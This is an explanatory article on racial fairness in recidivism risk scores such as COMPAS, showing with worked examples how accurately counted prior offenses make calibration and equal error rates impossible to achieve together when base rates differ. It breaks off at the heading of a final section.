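# Prior-Offense Counts and the Conflict Between Balance Criteria and Predictive Parity in Recidivism Scores

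## What is the dispute over error rates in recidivism scores?

A recidivism score estimates the chance that a person will be arrested or convicted again within a set period, often two years. It may be a number, say from 1 to 10, or a category such as low, medium or high risk. Courts, probation services and parole boards in the United States consult these scores when deciding whom to release and on what terms. Almost all of the scores are based partly on the prior-offense count, which is the number of earlier arrests or convictions on a person's record, as the scoring tool counts them.

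In 2016, recidivism scores became the subject of a public dispute about racial fairness. Critics found that in one Florida county, Black defendants who were never rearrested had been labeled higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants who were never rearrested. Defenders found that roughly the same share of Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk were later rearrested. Both findings fit the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* dates the start of the research literature on fair algorithms to this dispute.

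### What the scores contain and who uses them

The dispute concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells to courts and corrections departments. *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 article by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that opened the dispute, reports that COMPAS uses 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. They include whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take illegal drugs and how often the person got into fights at school. None is about race. The recidivism score may use far less information than the questionnaire collects, since Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, cites the company as saying that only six features go into it. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe groups them into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to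 10).

Officials use these scores at several points in a case. Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) describes setting parole and probation terms as a common use, and notes that the models typically pair a risk component with a "needs" component, which measures the need for services such as drug treatment. In 2016 ProPublica listed nine states that gave the results to judges at sentencing. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, an overview of AI in the justice system, names two other tools used in American courts, the VPRAI (a pretrial tool from Virginia) and the PSA (Public Safety Assessment). According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment, Explained*, nearly every state and the federal system have adopted risk assessment in some form.

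Recidivism scores can affect how long a defendant is imprisoned. In 2013 a Wisconsin prosecutor and defense lawyer agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. After seeing that COMPAS rated Zilly at high risk of future violence, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, a co-founder of Northpointe, later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, saying this would probably have been the original sentence without COMPAS. Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that using COMPAS in sentencing violated due process. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case a year later, as Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*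 recounts.

Criminologists were forecasting reoffending long before they used software, and until about the 1970s their forecasts often included race, nationality and skin color. Those inputs became politically unacceptable, but the criminal record stayed. People with long records are arrested again more often than people with short ones, so a formula without the count of prior offenses would be less accurate. The record is also already in the court's files, so nobody has to rely on the defendant's word for it. Judges would weigh it anyway. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, for example, set the range of punishment from the gravity of the current offense and a score for the prior record. Counting a person's own past offenses also looks fairer than asking about a parent's time in jail, which invites the complaint that the question punishes people for their families.

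The count has a visible weight in COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* contains a statistical model of the Broward scores, and in that model each further prior offense raised the odds of a medium or high score by about 31%, with age, sex, race, current charge and later rearrest held constant. It is not the only thing that matters, though. Vernon Prater, a white man of 41 with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest. Brisha Borden, a Black woman of 18 with four juvenile misdemeanors, scored 8 after picking up a child's bicycle and scooter. Age probably explains part of this, since defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score in the same model. (Borden had no new charges two years later. Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.)

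### The Broward County figures

ProPublica's reporters wanted to know whether such cases formed a pattern. They used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. For most of the analysis, recidivism meant a new arrest within two years. They compared errors for 7,214 people who they believed had two full years of follow-up, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. They treated every medium or high score (above 4) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

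The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova soon used these numbers as the starting point for a mathematical analysis in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016). The paper reports that among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk label. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk label. The base rates, meaning the share of each group that was rearrested, were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

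Northpointe answered that ProPublica had measured the wrong thing. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested, so the label was about equally accurate for both groups. The company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said that ProPublica's error figures were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This objection has merit, because a judge knows the label but not the outcome and must decide how far to trust the label.

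Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminologists outside the company, made a similar argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalyzed the data for Black and white defendants and compared rearrest rates within each risk band. In the low band 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested, in the medium band 53% and 56%, and in the high band 73% and 75%. The rates were thus nearly the same for both races, though higher for Black defendants in each band. Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had built the scale for people already under supervision, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones.

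The error gap remains despite both objections. Whatever the scale's designers intended, Broward County used it on pretrial defendants, who bore the errors. When ProPublica repeated its test and counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, instead of medium and high scores together, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants in the higher-risk category because they had a higher rearrest rate, but called this "not the whole story". COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in that category, though 51% were rearrested, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% were rearrested. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and still be biased from the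 defendant's.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that had inflated the two-year recidivism rate for the whole data set from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates of 51% and 39% are therefore probably both too high. Correcting the error also changes the accuracy figures for the labels, but it barely affects the false-positive and false-negative rates on which ProPublica based its charge.

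### The criteria, defined

Most of these claims can be calculated from four counts for each group, all from ProPublica. In the table, a "positive" is a person with a higher-risk label, and a label is "true" if it correctly predicted whether the person would be arrested again and "false" otherwise.

| | Low-risk label | Higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | True negatives: 990 Black, 1,139 white | False positives: 805 Black, 349 white |
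| Rearrested | False negatives: 532 Black, 461 white | True positives: 1,369 Black, 505 white |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders (the top row of the table) who were labeled high risk. It is 805 out of 1,795 (45%) for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 (23%) for white defendants. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders (the bottom row) who were labeled low risk. It is 532 out of 1,901 (28%) for Black defendants and 461 out of 966 (48%) for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in the revised *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, says that a score has error-rate balance when both rates are equal across groups, a condition that machine-learning researchers usually call equalized odds. ProPublica applied this standard, and COMPAS fails it. Chouldechova found that it fails at every cutoff for "high risk", including the stricter cutoff of 7 that some of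 ProPublica's critics preferred.

Predictive parity holds when the same share of people labeled high risk reoffends in each group. This share, called the positive predictive value, is the number of true positives divided by everyone labeled high risk. It is 1,369 out of 2,174 for Black defendants and 505 out of 854 for white defendants, which gives Northpointe's 63% and 59%. The two percentages are not exactly equal, but Chouldechova accepts that COMPAS satisfies the criterion at cutoffs of 4 and above.

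The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend who were predicted to, but even careful writers sometimes divide by everyone predicted to reoffend instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry defines the rate this way, and ProPublica's reply to Northpointe makes a similar mistake when it describes the 45% as a share of "higher risk defendants". With that denominator, the figures become 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, a small gap in the opposite direction. These figures equal 100% minus the positive predictive value, so anyone who calls them false-positive rates is applying Northpointe's criterion under the name of ProPublica's.

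The remaining criteria apply to the scores themselves, before anyone draws a line between low and high. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives the standard statement of these criteria and treats a score as a probability. Calibration within groups requires each score to match the reoffending rate in each group, so that about 40% of Black defendants with a score of 40% reoffend, and about 40% of white defendants with that score do too. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so researchers can directly check only Chouldechova's looser version, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Flores and colleagues ran this kind of test.

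A score can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity, which requires that people flagged as high-risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. Suppose that only two scores, 60% and 90%, lie above the high-risk line, and that people with each score reoffend at exactly that rate in both groups. If three quarters of the flagged people in one group have the 90% score, 82.5% of that group's flagged members will reoffend. If only a quarter of the flagged people in the other group have it, 67.5% of them will reoffend.

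Kleinberg and colleagues then divide people by outcome, with reoffenders as the positive class and non-reoffenders as the negative class. ("Positive" here refers to the outcome, while in "false positive" it refers to the label.) Balance for the negative class requires non-reoffenders to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class requires the same of reoffenders. If non-reoffenders averaged 40% in one group and 25% in the other, those in the first group would be rated as higher risk with, in the paper's phrase, "nothing to warrant these higher scores" in their conduct. Error-rate balance applies the same idea to scores that can only be 0 or 1. The average score of non-reoffenders is then the false-positive rate, and the average score of reoffenders is 100% minus the false-negative rate.

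Kleinberg and colleagues interpret the controversy as one side showing that COMPAS violates the two balance conditions and the other showing that it satisfies calibration. Each side was right about its own criterion. Northpointe could not have resolved the dispute with a better formula, because researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can meet both sides' demands when base rates differ between groups. ProPublica covered this finding in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

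The proof concerns base rates and does not explain how a particular score comes to treat two groups differently. COMPAS has no input for race, so two defendants with identical answers and records get the same score. Any racial gap in its labels must therefore come from the answers and records. The prior-offense count is among the most heavily weighted of these inputs, and it is the one courts are least likely to give up. The next question is what follows if the groups differ in their prior records.

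## How can accurately counted prior offenses produce unequal error rates?

Suppose a court counts every defendant's prior offenses correctly, and a score converts each count into the exact probability of reoffending. The score does not use race, and a given record predicts the same risk in every group. If one group has longer records on average, it will still have a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, as Black defendants did in Broward County.

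### A model with no bias in it

Kleinberg and colleagues model this situation. Each person has a set of features, which is all the information the scoring procedure has about them. Among people with the same features, a certain fraction will reoffend. The procedure is given that fraction but cannot identify which people will reoffend.

Each person also belongs to one of two groups. The groups may differ in how common each set of features is, but people with the same features have the same chance of reoffending whichever group they belong to. The scoring rule uses only the features. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a rule with no access to group membership can still treat the groups differently.

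The features can be anything, including a long questionnaire or the output of an existing tool. The only requirement is that people with the same feature values reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the scores of a well-calibrated tool meet it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the only feature is the prior-offense count.

### Two groups with different records

Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 defendants. In both, people with no priors have a 20% chance of reoffending, people with one or two priors have a 40% chance, and people with three or more have a 70% chance. Group A has 500 people with no priors, 300 with one or two, and 200 with three or more. Group B has 200, 300 and 500 in the same categories. Each person's score is their true chance of reoffending.

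| Prior offenses | Score | Group A: reoffend / do not | Group B: reoffend / do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100 / 400 | 40 / 160 |
| One or two | 40% | 120 / 180 | 120 / 180 |
| Three or more | 70% | 140 / 60 | 350 / 150 |
| All | | 360 / 640 | 510 / 490 |

The base rates are 36% in group A and 51% in group B. The score is calibrated within groups because, in each row of the table, both groups reoffend at the same rate. In the bottom band, for instance, 140 of 200 people in group A and 350 of 500 in group B reoffend, or 70% of each.

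Balance fails, however, because both non-reoffenders and reoffenders have higher average scores in group B than in group A. Group A's 640 non-reoffenders are 400 people with a score of 0.20, 180 with 0.40 and 60 with 0.70, so their scores add up to 194 and average 0.30. Group B's 490 non-reoffenders have scores that add up to 209 and average 0.43. The reoffenders average 0.46 in group A and 0.59 in group B.

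If the court labels everyone with three or more priors high risk, predictive parity holds, since 70% of the people with that label reoffend in each group. But the label falls on 60 of group A's 640 non-reoffenders and 150 of group B's 490, so the false-positive rates are 9.4% and 30.6%. Among reoffenders, 220 of 360 in group A and 160 of 510 in group B get the low-risk label, so the false-negative rates are 61.1% and 31.4%. ProPublica and Northpointe could make the same arguments about these 2,000 people, and both would have their figures right.

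### Where the gap comes from

With this cutoff, a group's false-positive rate is the share of its non-reoffenders who have three or more priors. Group B's non-reoffenders come from a population with longer records, and a person's existing record stays the same length if they don't reoffend. A third of them have no priors, compared with nearly two thirds of group A's non-reoffenders. Because the score depends only on the record, group B's non-reoffenders score higher on average.

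The same thing happens among reoffenders, to group A's advantage. Of its 360 reoffenders, 100 had no priors and another 120 had one or two. The court had little reason to expect any particular one of these 220 people to reoffend, and they all got the low-risk label. In group B, 350 of the 510 reoffenders had long records, so most got the high-risk label.

A defendant with three or more priors has a 30% chance of turning out to be a false positive, whether in group A or group B. But 500 people in group B face that chance, compared with 200 in group A. Comparing only people with equal records removes the gap in error rates, though this step has its own complications.

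Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, show that when a score is calibrated, a group's false-positive rate equals the share of the group that gets the high-risk label, times the share of those labels that prove wrong, divided by the share of the group that does not reoffend. For group A that is 0.20 × 0.30 ÷ 0.64, and for group B it is 0.50 × 0.30 ÷ 0.49. The middle term is the same for both groups because predictive parity holds, so the gap comes from the other two. Group B gets the label 2.5 times as often, and its smaller share of non-reoffenders raises its rate by a further factor of 1.3.

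The size of the gap in average scores is also predictable. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) take any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole and multiply its average squared error by the difference between a group's share of the reoffenders and its share of the non-reoffenders. The product is a fixed total that must appear as some combination of imbalance among reoffenders, imbalance among non-reoffenders, and miscalibration within groups.

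The example lets us check this. The average squared error is 0.2015. Group B makes up 58.6% of reoffenders and 43.4% of non-reoffenders, a difference of 15.3 percentage points. Multiplying the error by this difference gives about 0.031. Because the score is calibrated in each group, all of this must appear as imbalance. Each class's gap has a weight proportional to the size of the class and to how evenly the two groups are mixed within it. The gap is 0.123 among non-reoffenders, with a weight of 0.139, and 0.129 among reoffenders, with a weight of 0.106. The weighted gaps also add up to 0.031.

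The total is smaller when the score is more accurate or the groups' base rates are closer. It reaches zero only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal, which is one way of stating the impossibility theorem. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

### What the gap says about the score

In the example, the score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders equally well in both groups, as measured by AUC (area under the curve), despite the unequal error rates. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender from the same group, counting ties as half. It is 71% for both groups, and random scores would give 50%.

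A similar pattern appears in Broward County. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) used all the information in ProPublica's data to predict arrests for violent offenses. Among the defendants, 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for such an offense. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet at a common cutoff the false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute this to a difference in how risk is distributed in the two groups. Because of that difference, a single cutoff leaves a different mix of people on each side of it.

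Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the cutoff, and a decision-maker who uses the same cutoff for everyone holds everyone to the same standard. But error rates average over people at every distance from the cutoff, so they also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which a group's false-positive rate changes while the treatment of existing defendants stays the same. Prosecutors start charging low-level drug offenses, mainly against Black people, and courts release the new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. This arguably hurts the Black community, but it lowers the community's false-positive rate because the denominator now includes more non-reoffenders. The same would happen in group B if 300 more people with no priors entered the system. About 240 of them would not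 reoffend, and the false-positive rate would fall from 30.6% to 20.5% even though all existing high-risk labels stayed in place.

None of this shows that any actual score is unbiased. An unequal standard can produce the same kind of gap. Suppose group B had the same records as group A, but the court labeled members of group B high risk if they had one or more priors and members of group A only if they had three or more. The false-positive rates would be 9.4% for group A and 37.5% for group B, this time because of discrimination. Someone who saw only the false-positive rates could not tell this case from the original one. The share of people labeled high risk who reoffend would help here, since it would be 70% in group A and 52% in group B, but that figure can also mislead.

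### Why calibration does not guarantee predictive parity

With the original records, lowering the cutoff to one prior for everyone gives 500 people in group A the high-risk label, and 260 of them (52%) reoffend. In group B, 800 people get the label and 470 (58.75%) reoffend. Predictive parity fails at this cutoff, although the score is unchanged and still perfectly calibrated.

| | Cutoff at three priors: A | Cutoff at three priors: B | Cutoff at one prior: A | Cutoff at one prior: B |
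|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 9.4% | 30.6% | 37.5% | 67.3% |
| False-negative rate | 61.1% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 7.8% |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 70% | 70% | 52% | 58.75% |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 27.5% | 32% | 20% | 20% |

Predictive parity groups together everyone above the cutoff, whatever their scores. Canetti and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated score, the share of high-risk people who reoffend equals their average score. With the cutoff at one prior, the high-risk people in group A are 300 with a score of 40% and 200 with a score of 70%, while those in group B are 300 at 40% and 500 at 70%, so group B's average is higher. With the cutoff at three priors, everyone above it has a score of 70%, so the averages must be equal and the parity results from where the cutoff was placed.

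More generally, if every score occurs in both groups, a common cutoff that labels only people with the top score always gives equal shares. Canetti and colleagues also construct a calibrated score for which no other common cutoff gives equal shares. Labeling only people with the top score is often useless in practice, because the risk of people with lower scores might also concern a court.

The bottom row of the table matters to anyone who also wants the low-risk label to be equally reliable in both groups. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) define predictive parity to cover both labels, and they note that some authors use the term for the high-risk label alone. By their definition, the example violates parity at either cutoff, because only the high-risk label is equally reliable at three priors and only the low-risk label is at one prior. They stress that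 a single cutoff generally breaks parity even if the scores are the true probabilities, as they are here.

An auditor who relied on predictive parity could therefore accuse an even-handed court of bias. At the one-prior cutoff, the high-risk label is wrong more often in group A, so the court seems too quick to apply it there. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the same mistake can arise with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race. Searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers, so the officers appear to search black drivers on weaker grounds.

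Adding the overall search rate to the comparison does not solve the problem. In another of Simoiu and colleagues' hypothetical cases, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue. These figures are equally consistent with officers searching red drivers at a lower level of suspicion than blue drivers (30% against 35%) and with the reverse (25% for blue drivers against 30% for red). The two scenarios differ in how risk is spread among blue drivers, which cannot be determined from the search and success rates.

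A court could restore parity for the high-risk label by using group membership, as Canetti and colleagues explain. In the example, the court would keep the one-prior cutoff for group B. In group A, it would label everyone with three or more priors, plus 120 of the 300 people with one or two, chosen at random. Then 188 of the 320 people labeled high-risk in group A (58.75%) would reoffend, the same rate as in group B. But two people with one prior and the same 40% chance of reoffending would face different rules because of their group. The false-positive rate would drop to 20.6% in group A and stay at 67.3% in group B, so the gap that ProPublica objected to would grow.

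Sorting scores into a few broad categories has the same effect as applying a cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that labels such as low, medium and high will usually not be calibrated, even if the finer scores behind them are. This may explain some of the difference that Flores and colleagues found in the low COMPAS band, where 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested. If a larger share of the Black defendants in that band had 3s and 4s and a smaller share had 1s, a difference would appear even if each of the ten scores were perfectly calibrated.

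### How well real defendants fit the model

The example assumes that people with three priors have a 70% chance of reoffending in either group. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem loses no generality by assuming this, because the features can include any difference between the groups. But if a score leaves group out, the assumption can be false, because people with three priors may reoffend at different rates in the two groups.

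COMPAS does not account for gender, and in Broward County women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute this difference to women reoffending less than men with similar criminal histories. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and in the Loomis case its supreme court accepted the practice because it made the scores more accurate.

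In their 2023 revision of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues go further and say that risk estimates that leave out group membership are typically miscalibrated in practice. Some evidence suggests this is true for race as well. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that the recidivism rates of otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data differ by 12% to 19%, depending on the method. Its explanation is that biased arrests probably inflate the measured rate for Black people.

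If that is right, the example's equal chances oversimplify the situation in Broward County. Differences in prior records would still produce unequal error rates there, but they would not be the only cause, and a score could be well calibrated to rearrest while mispredicting crime.

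## Can the score be redesigned to satisfy both sides?

Every score in the two-group example is a true probability, yet balance fails. A designer might try to fix this by leaving out the prior-offense count, moving the cutoff for one group, or collecting better data. Two short proofs, one about scores and one about high-risk and low-risk labels, show the limits of any fix.

### The proof for scores

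Kleinberg and colleagues start from calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 40% of the people in a group with a score of 40% reoffend. Those people's scores then add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same holds at every other score, so a whole group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders. In the example, the totals are 360 for group A and 510 for group B.

Balance requires the average score of non-reoffenders, x, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of reoffenders, y. A group's total is its number of non-reoffenders times x plus its number of reoffenders times y, which gives one equation per group:

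- Group A: 640x + 360y = 360
- Group B: 490x + 510y = 510

The two equations describe straight lines that cross only where x = 0 and y = 1. At that point, every non-reoffender has a score of 0 and every reoffender has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would be the same, and any point on that line would satisfy both equations.

Rearranging the equations shows why the lines differ. Calibration requires a group's scores to add up to its number of reoffenders, so the non-reoffenders' total score must equal the total amount by which reoffenders' scores fall short of 1. Therefore x ÷ (1 − y) must equal the group's odds of reoffending, or the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender. These odds are 0.56 in group A and 1.04 in group B, so a single pair of averages cannot produce both ratios.

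The argument applies however the scores are produced, whether by a formula or by a judge who estimates risk by intuition. It also applies to a formula that uses race, because Kleinberg and colleagues allow features that only one group's members can have.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a calibrated score can still be unbalanced. Giving everyone the base rate as a score always satisfies all three conditions, but a judge couldn't use that score to distinguish between individuals. Suppose a third group had the same 36% base rate as group A, but each of its members had exactly a 36% chance of reoffending. Its non-reoffenders would have an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for group A's, even though both groups' scores would be calibrated.

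### The proof for labels

Chouldechova proves the conflict for labels with an identity that links a group's base rate (p), its false-positive rate (FPR), its false-negative rate (FNR) and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of high-risk people who reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. Reoffenders labeled high risk make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders with the same label. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − p, the non-reoffenders' share of the group, gives the false-positive rate. With the cutoff at three priors, the formula gives 0.563 × 0.429 × 0.389 = 9.4% for group A and 1.041 × 0.429 × 0.686 = 30.6% for group B, the same rates as a direct count.

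A group's false-positive rate equals its odds of reoffending multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV and by (1 − FNR). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must therefore differ. Changing the score's inputs or cutoff can't prevent this, because the identity holds for any set of labels.

The identity also shows that Northpointe could attribute only part of the COMPAS gap in false-positive rates to base rates. In ProPublica's counts, the odds of rearrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal false-negative rates, the Black false-positive rate would therefore have been 1.63 times the white rate. It was 1.91 times as high. COMPAS labeled 72% of Black reoffenders higher-risk but only 52% of white reoffenders, which widened the gap. The higher-risk label was also slightly more often correct for Black defendants,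 which narrowed it.

### How far a small tolerance helps

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if a court accepts small differences between groups. A score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The smaller the violations, the closer the score must be to one of these cases.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound on a score's average error, which is the average distance between the score and the outcome, with 1 for reoffending and 0 for not. The gap in base rates multiplied by the average error in either group cannot exceed the gap in the groups' average miscalibration plus a weighted average of the two balance gaps. Suppose a court requires calibration within groups and tolerates balance gaps of two percentage points. If base rates differ by 15 points, the average error in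 each group can be at most 0.02 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.13. The prior-offense count has an average error of 0.39 in group A, so the court would need a score with about a third of that error.

### Leaving out the prior-offense count

The prior-offense count is the only feature in the example, so without it the court can only give all 2,000 people the overall reoffending rate, 43.5%. The average score is then 43.5% for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders in each group, so balance holds. Calibration within groups fails because 36% of group A and 51% of group B reoffend. The score overstates group A's risk and understates group B's by 7.5 points each. It also gives the same score to people with a 20% chance of reoffending and people with a 70% chance.

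A real tool would still have other inputs without prior-offense counts. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, describes a tool they built purely for research, using the records of more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. A 19-year-old man gets 16 points for age and sex alone, and a 45-year-old man gets 6. Certain kinds of current charges add one point. The remaining points come from convictions, missed court dates, past sentences, open cases and probation. Without these items, the tool would mostly measure age and would barely distinguish a teenager with no record from one with five convictions. Whether balance improved would depend on how age and charges differ between the groups.

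### Flagging by lottery

The identity leaves a designer three options, which Chouldechova sets out: let the false-negative rates, the false-positive rates, or the PPVs differ.

In the example, the court can take the first option by drawing lots in group B. It still labels everyone in group A with three or more priors high risk, but in group B it labels only 30.6% of such people high risk, or about 153 of 500. Each of the 500 has a 70% chance of reoffending, so predictive parity still holds. About 46 of group B's 490 non-reoffenders get the label, which matches group A's false-positive rate of 9.4%. But the court now labels about 403 of group B's 510 reoffenders low risk, which raises the group's false-negative rate from 31% to 79%, compared with 61% in group A.

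Better information would not remove this drawback. When two groups have the same PPV and the same nonzero false-positive rate, the identity implies that the share of reoffenders labeled high risk in each group is inversely proportional to that group's odds of reoffending. In the example, group B's share is always 54% of group A's. Even if the court labeled every reoffender in group A high risk, it would miss 46% of those in group B.

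Chouldechova estimates the same trade-off for COMPAS. If the PPV for Black defendants equaled the 59% for white defendants, matching the white false-positive rate would raise the Black false-negative rate from 28% to about 70%. The score would then label roughly 1,300 Black reoffenders low risk, compared with the 532 that COMPAS labeled low risk.

The second option is a less extreme lottery in which the court labels about 283 of the 500 people high risk. Both groups then have a false-negative rate of 61%, but the false-positive rate is 17% in group B and 9% in group A.

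Chouldechova shows how such gaps affect punishment. If the high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the gap in average penalty between two groups' non-reoffenders equals that penalty times the gap in their false-positive rates. Among reoffenders, it equals the penalty times the gap in false-negative rates, and the group with the lower rate gets the larger average penalty. If the label adds 12 months, then under the original cutoff non-reoffenders in group B serve 2.5 months more on average than those in group A, and reoffenders serve 3.6 months more. The first lottery closes the gap among non-reoffenders but reverses it among reoffenders, so that those in group B serve 2.1 months less on average than those in group A.

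### Separate cutoffs for each group

Chouldechova suspects that the third option, unequal PPVs, may be the best in at least some cases, since the other two help one class of defendants and may harm the other. A court can take this option by using a different cutoff for each group. In the example, it could label people high risk if they have one or more priors in group A, or three or more in group B. The false-positive rates would then be 37.5% for group A and 30.6% for group B, and the false-negative rates 27.8% and 31.4%.

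A lottery is again needed to make the error rates exactly equal. The court labels as high risk all 200 people in group A with three or more priors, plus 180 of the 300 with one or two, chosen at random. In group B it labels 430 of the 500 people with three or more, also chosen at random. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of 26% and a false-negative rate of 41%. But 56% of the people labeled high risk in group A reoffend, compared with 70% in group B, so the label now indicates a different risk in each group.

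The court can attach a calibrated score to these labels by giving each person the actual reoffending rate for their group and label. In group A, high-risk people get 55.8% and the rest get 23.9%. In group B, the scores are 70% and 36.7%. A single cutoff of 50% then gives both groups the same error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when such scores exist, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts. This is as close as a designer can come to satisfying both sides. The score is calibrated within groups and the labels meet ProPublica's standard, but the labels fail Northpointe's predictive parity, and the average scores of non-reoffenders still differ, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires. The court also has to discard information, so someone in group A with three priors, who has a 70% chance of reoffending, gets a score of 55.8%.

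All of these schemes treat two people with the same record differently because of their group. Picard and colleagues call race-specific models "a cure worse than the disease". A court would have to decide each defendant's race, and any decision based on a race-specific assessment would invite a challenge under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

Picard and colleagues looked for race-neutral rules instead. If New York had detained everyone in the top two of their tool's five risk categories, the false-positive rate would have been 23% for Black defendants, 17% for Hispanic defendants and 10% for white defendants. Detaining only the top category would have lowered these rates to 10%, 7% and 3%. The gap between the Black and white rates shrinks from 13 percentage points to 7, but the ratio of the two rates grows from 2.3 to 3.3.

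Another of their rules detains people in the top two categories only if the charge is a violent felony or domestic violence. It would have held 13% of Black, 14% of Hispanic and 13% of white defendants, about half as many people as New York's judges held in 2015. Picard and colleagues put its false-positive rates at 16%, 16% and 14%. These figures look doubtful. A false-positive rate can exceed the detention rate only if the people detained reoffend less often than defendants in general, which would be strange for a rule that selects from the highest risk categories. The rule would also release many people who go on to reoffend. In the two-year follow-up, police rearrested 43% of Black and 26% of white defendants, so even if every person detained were a future reoffender, the rule would release about 70% of Black reoffenders and half of white ones.

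The judges' decisions showed the same conflict between the two criteria. Their false-positive rates were fairly close, at 21% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. Combined with detention rates of 31% and 22%, respectively, these imply that roughly 60% of the Black defendants they detained were later rearrested, compared with fewer than half of those white defendants they detained. The judges came closer to error-rate balance than the tool did, but were further from predictive parity.

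### Better prediction

Perfect prediction would end the conflict, so a more accurate score should at least ease it. Suppose the court knew in advance the true outcome for a randomly chosen half of all defendants and scored the other half by their prior offenses. Both balance gaps in the example would halve, from about 12 and 13 points to about 6 each. To reduce them to two points, the court would have to know the outcomes for about 85% of defendants.

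The tool that Picard and colleagues built falls far short of this accuracy. Its AUC is 0.745 for all defendants, while the example's score, which uses only priors, reaches 0.73 across all 2,000 people. Better data is the only repair that can preserve calibration without using group membership in the decision, but the improvement would have to be enormous.

### Weaker criteria

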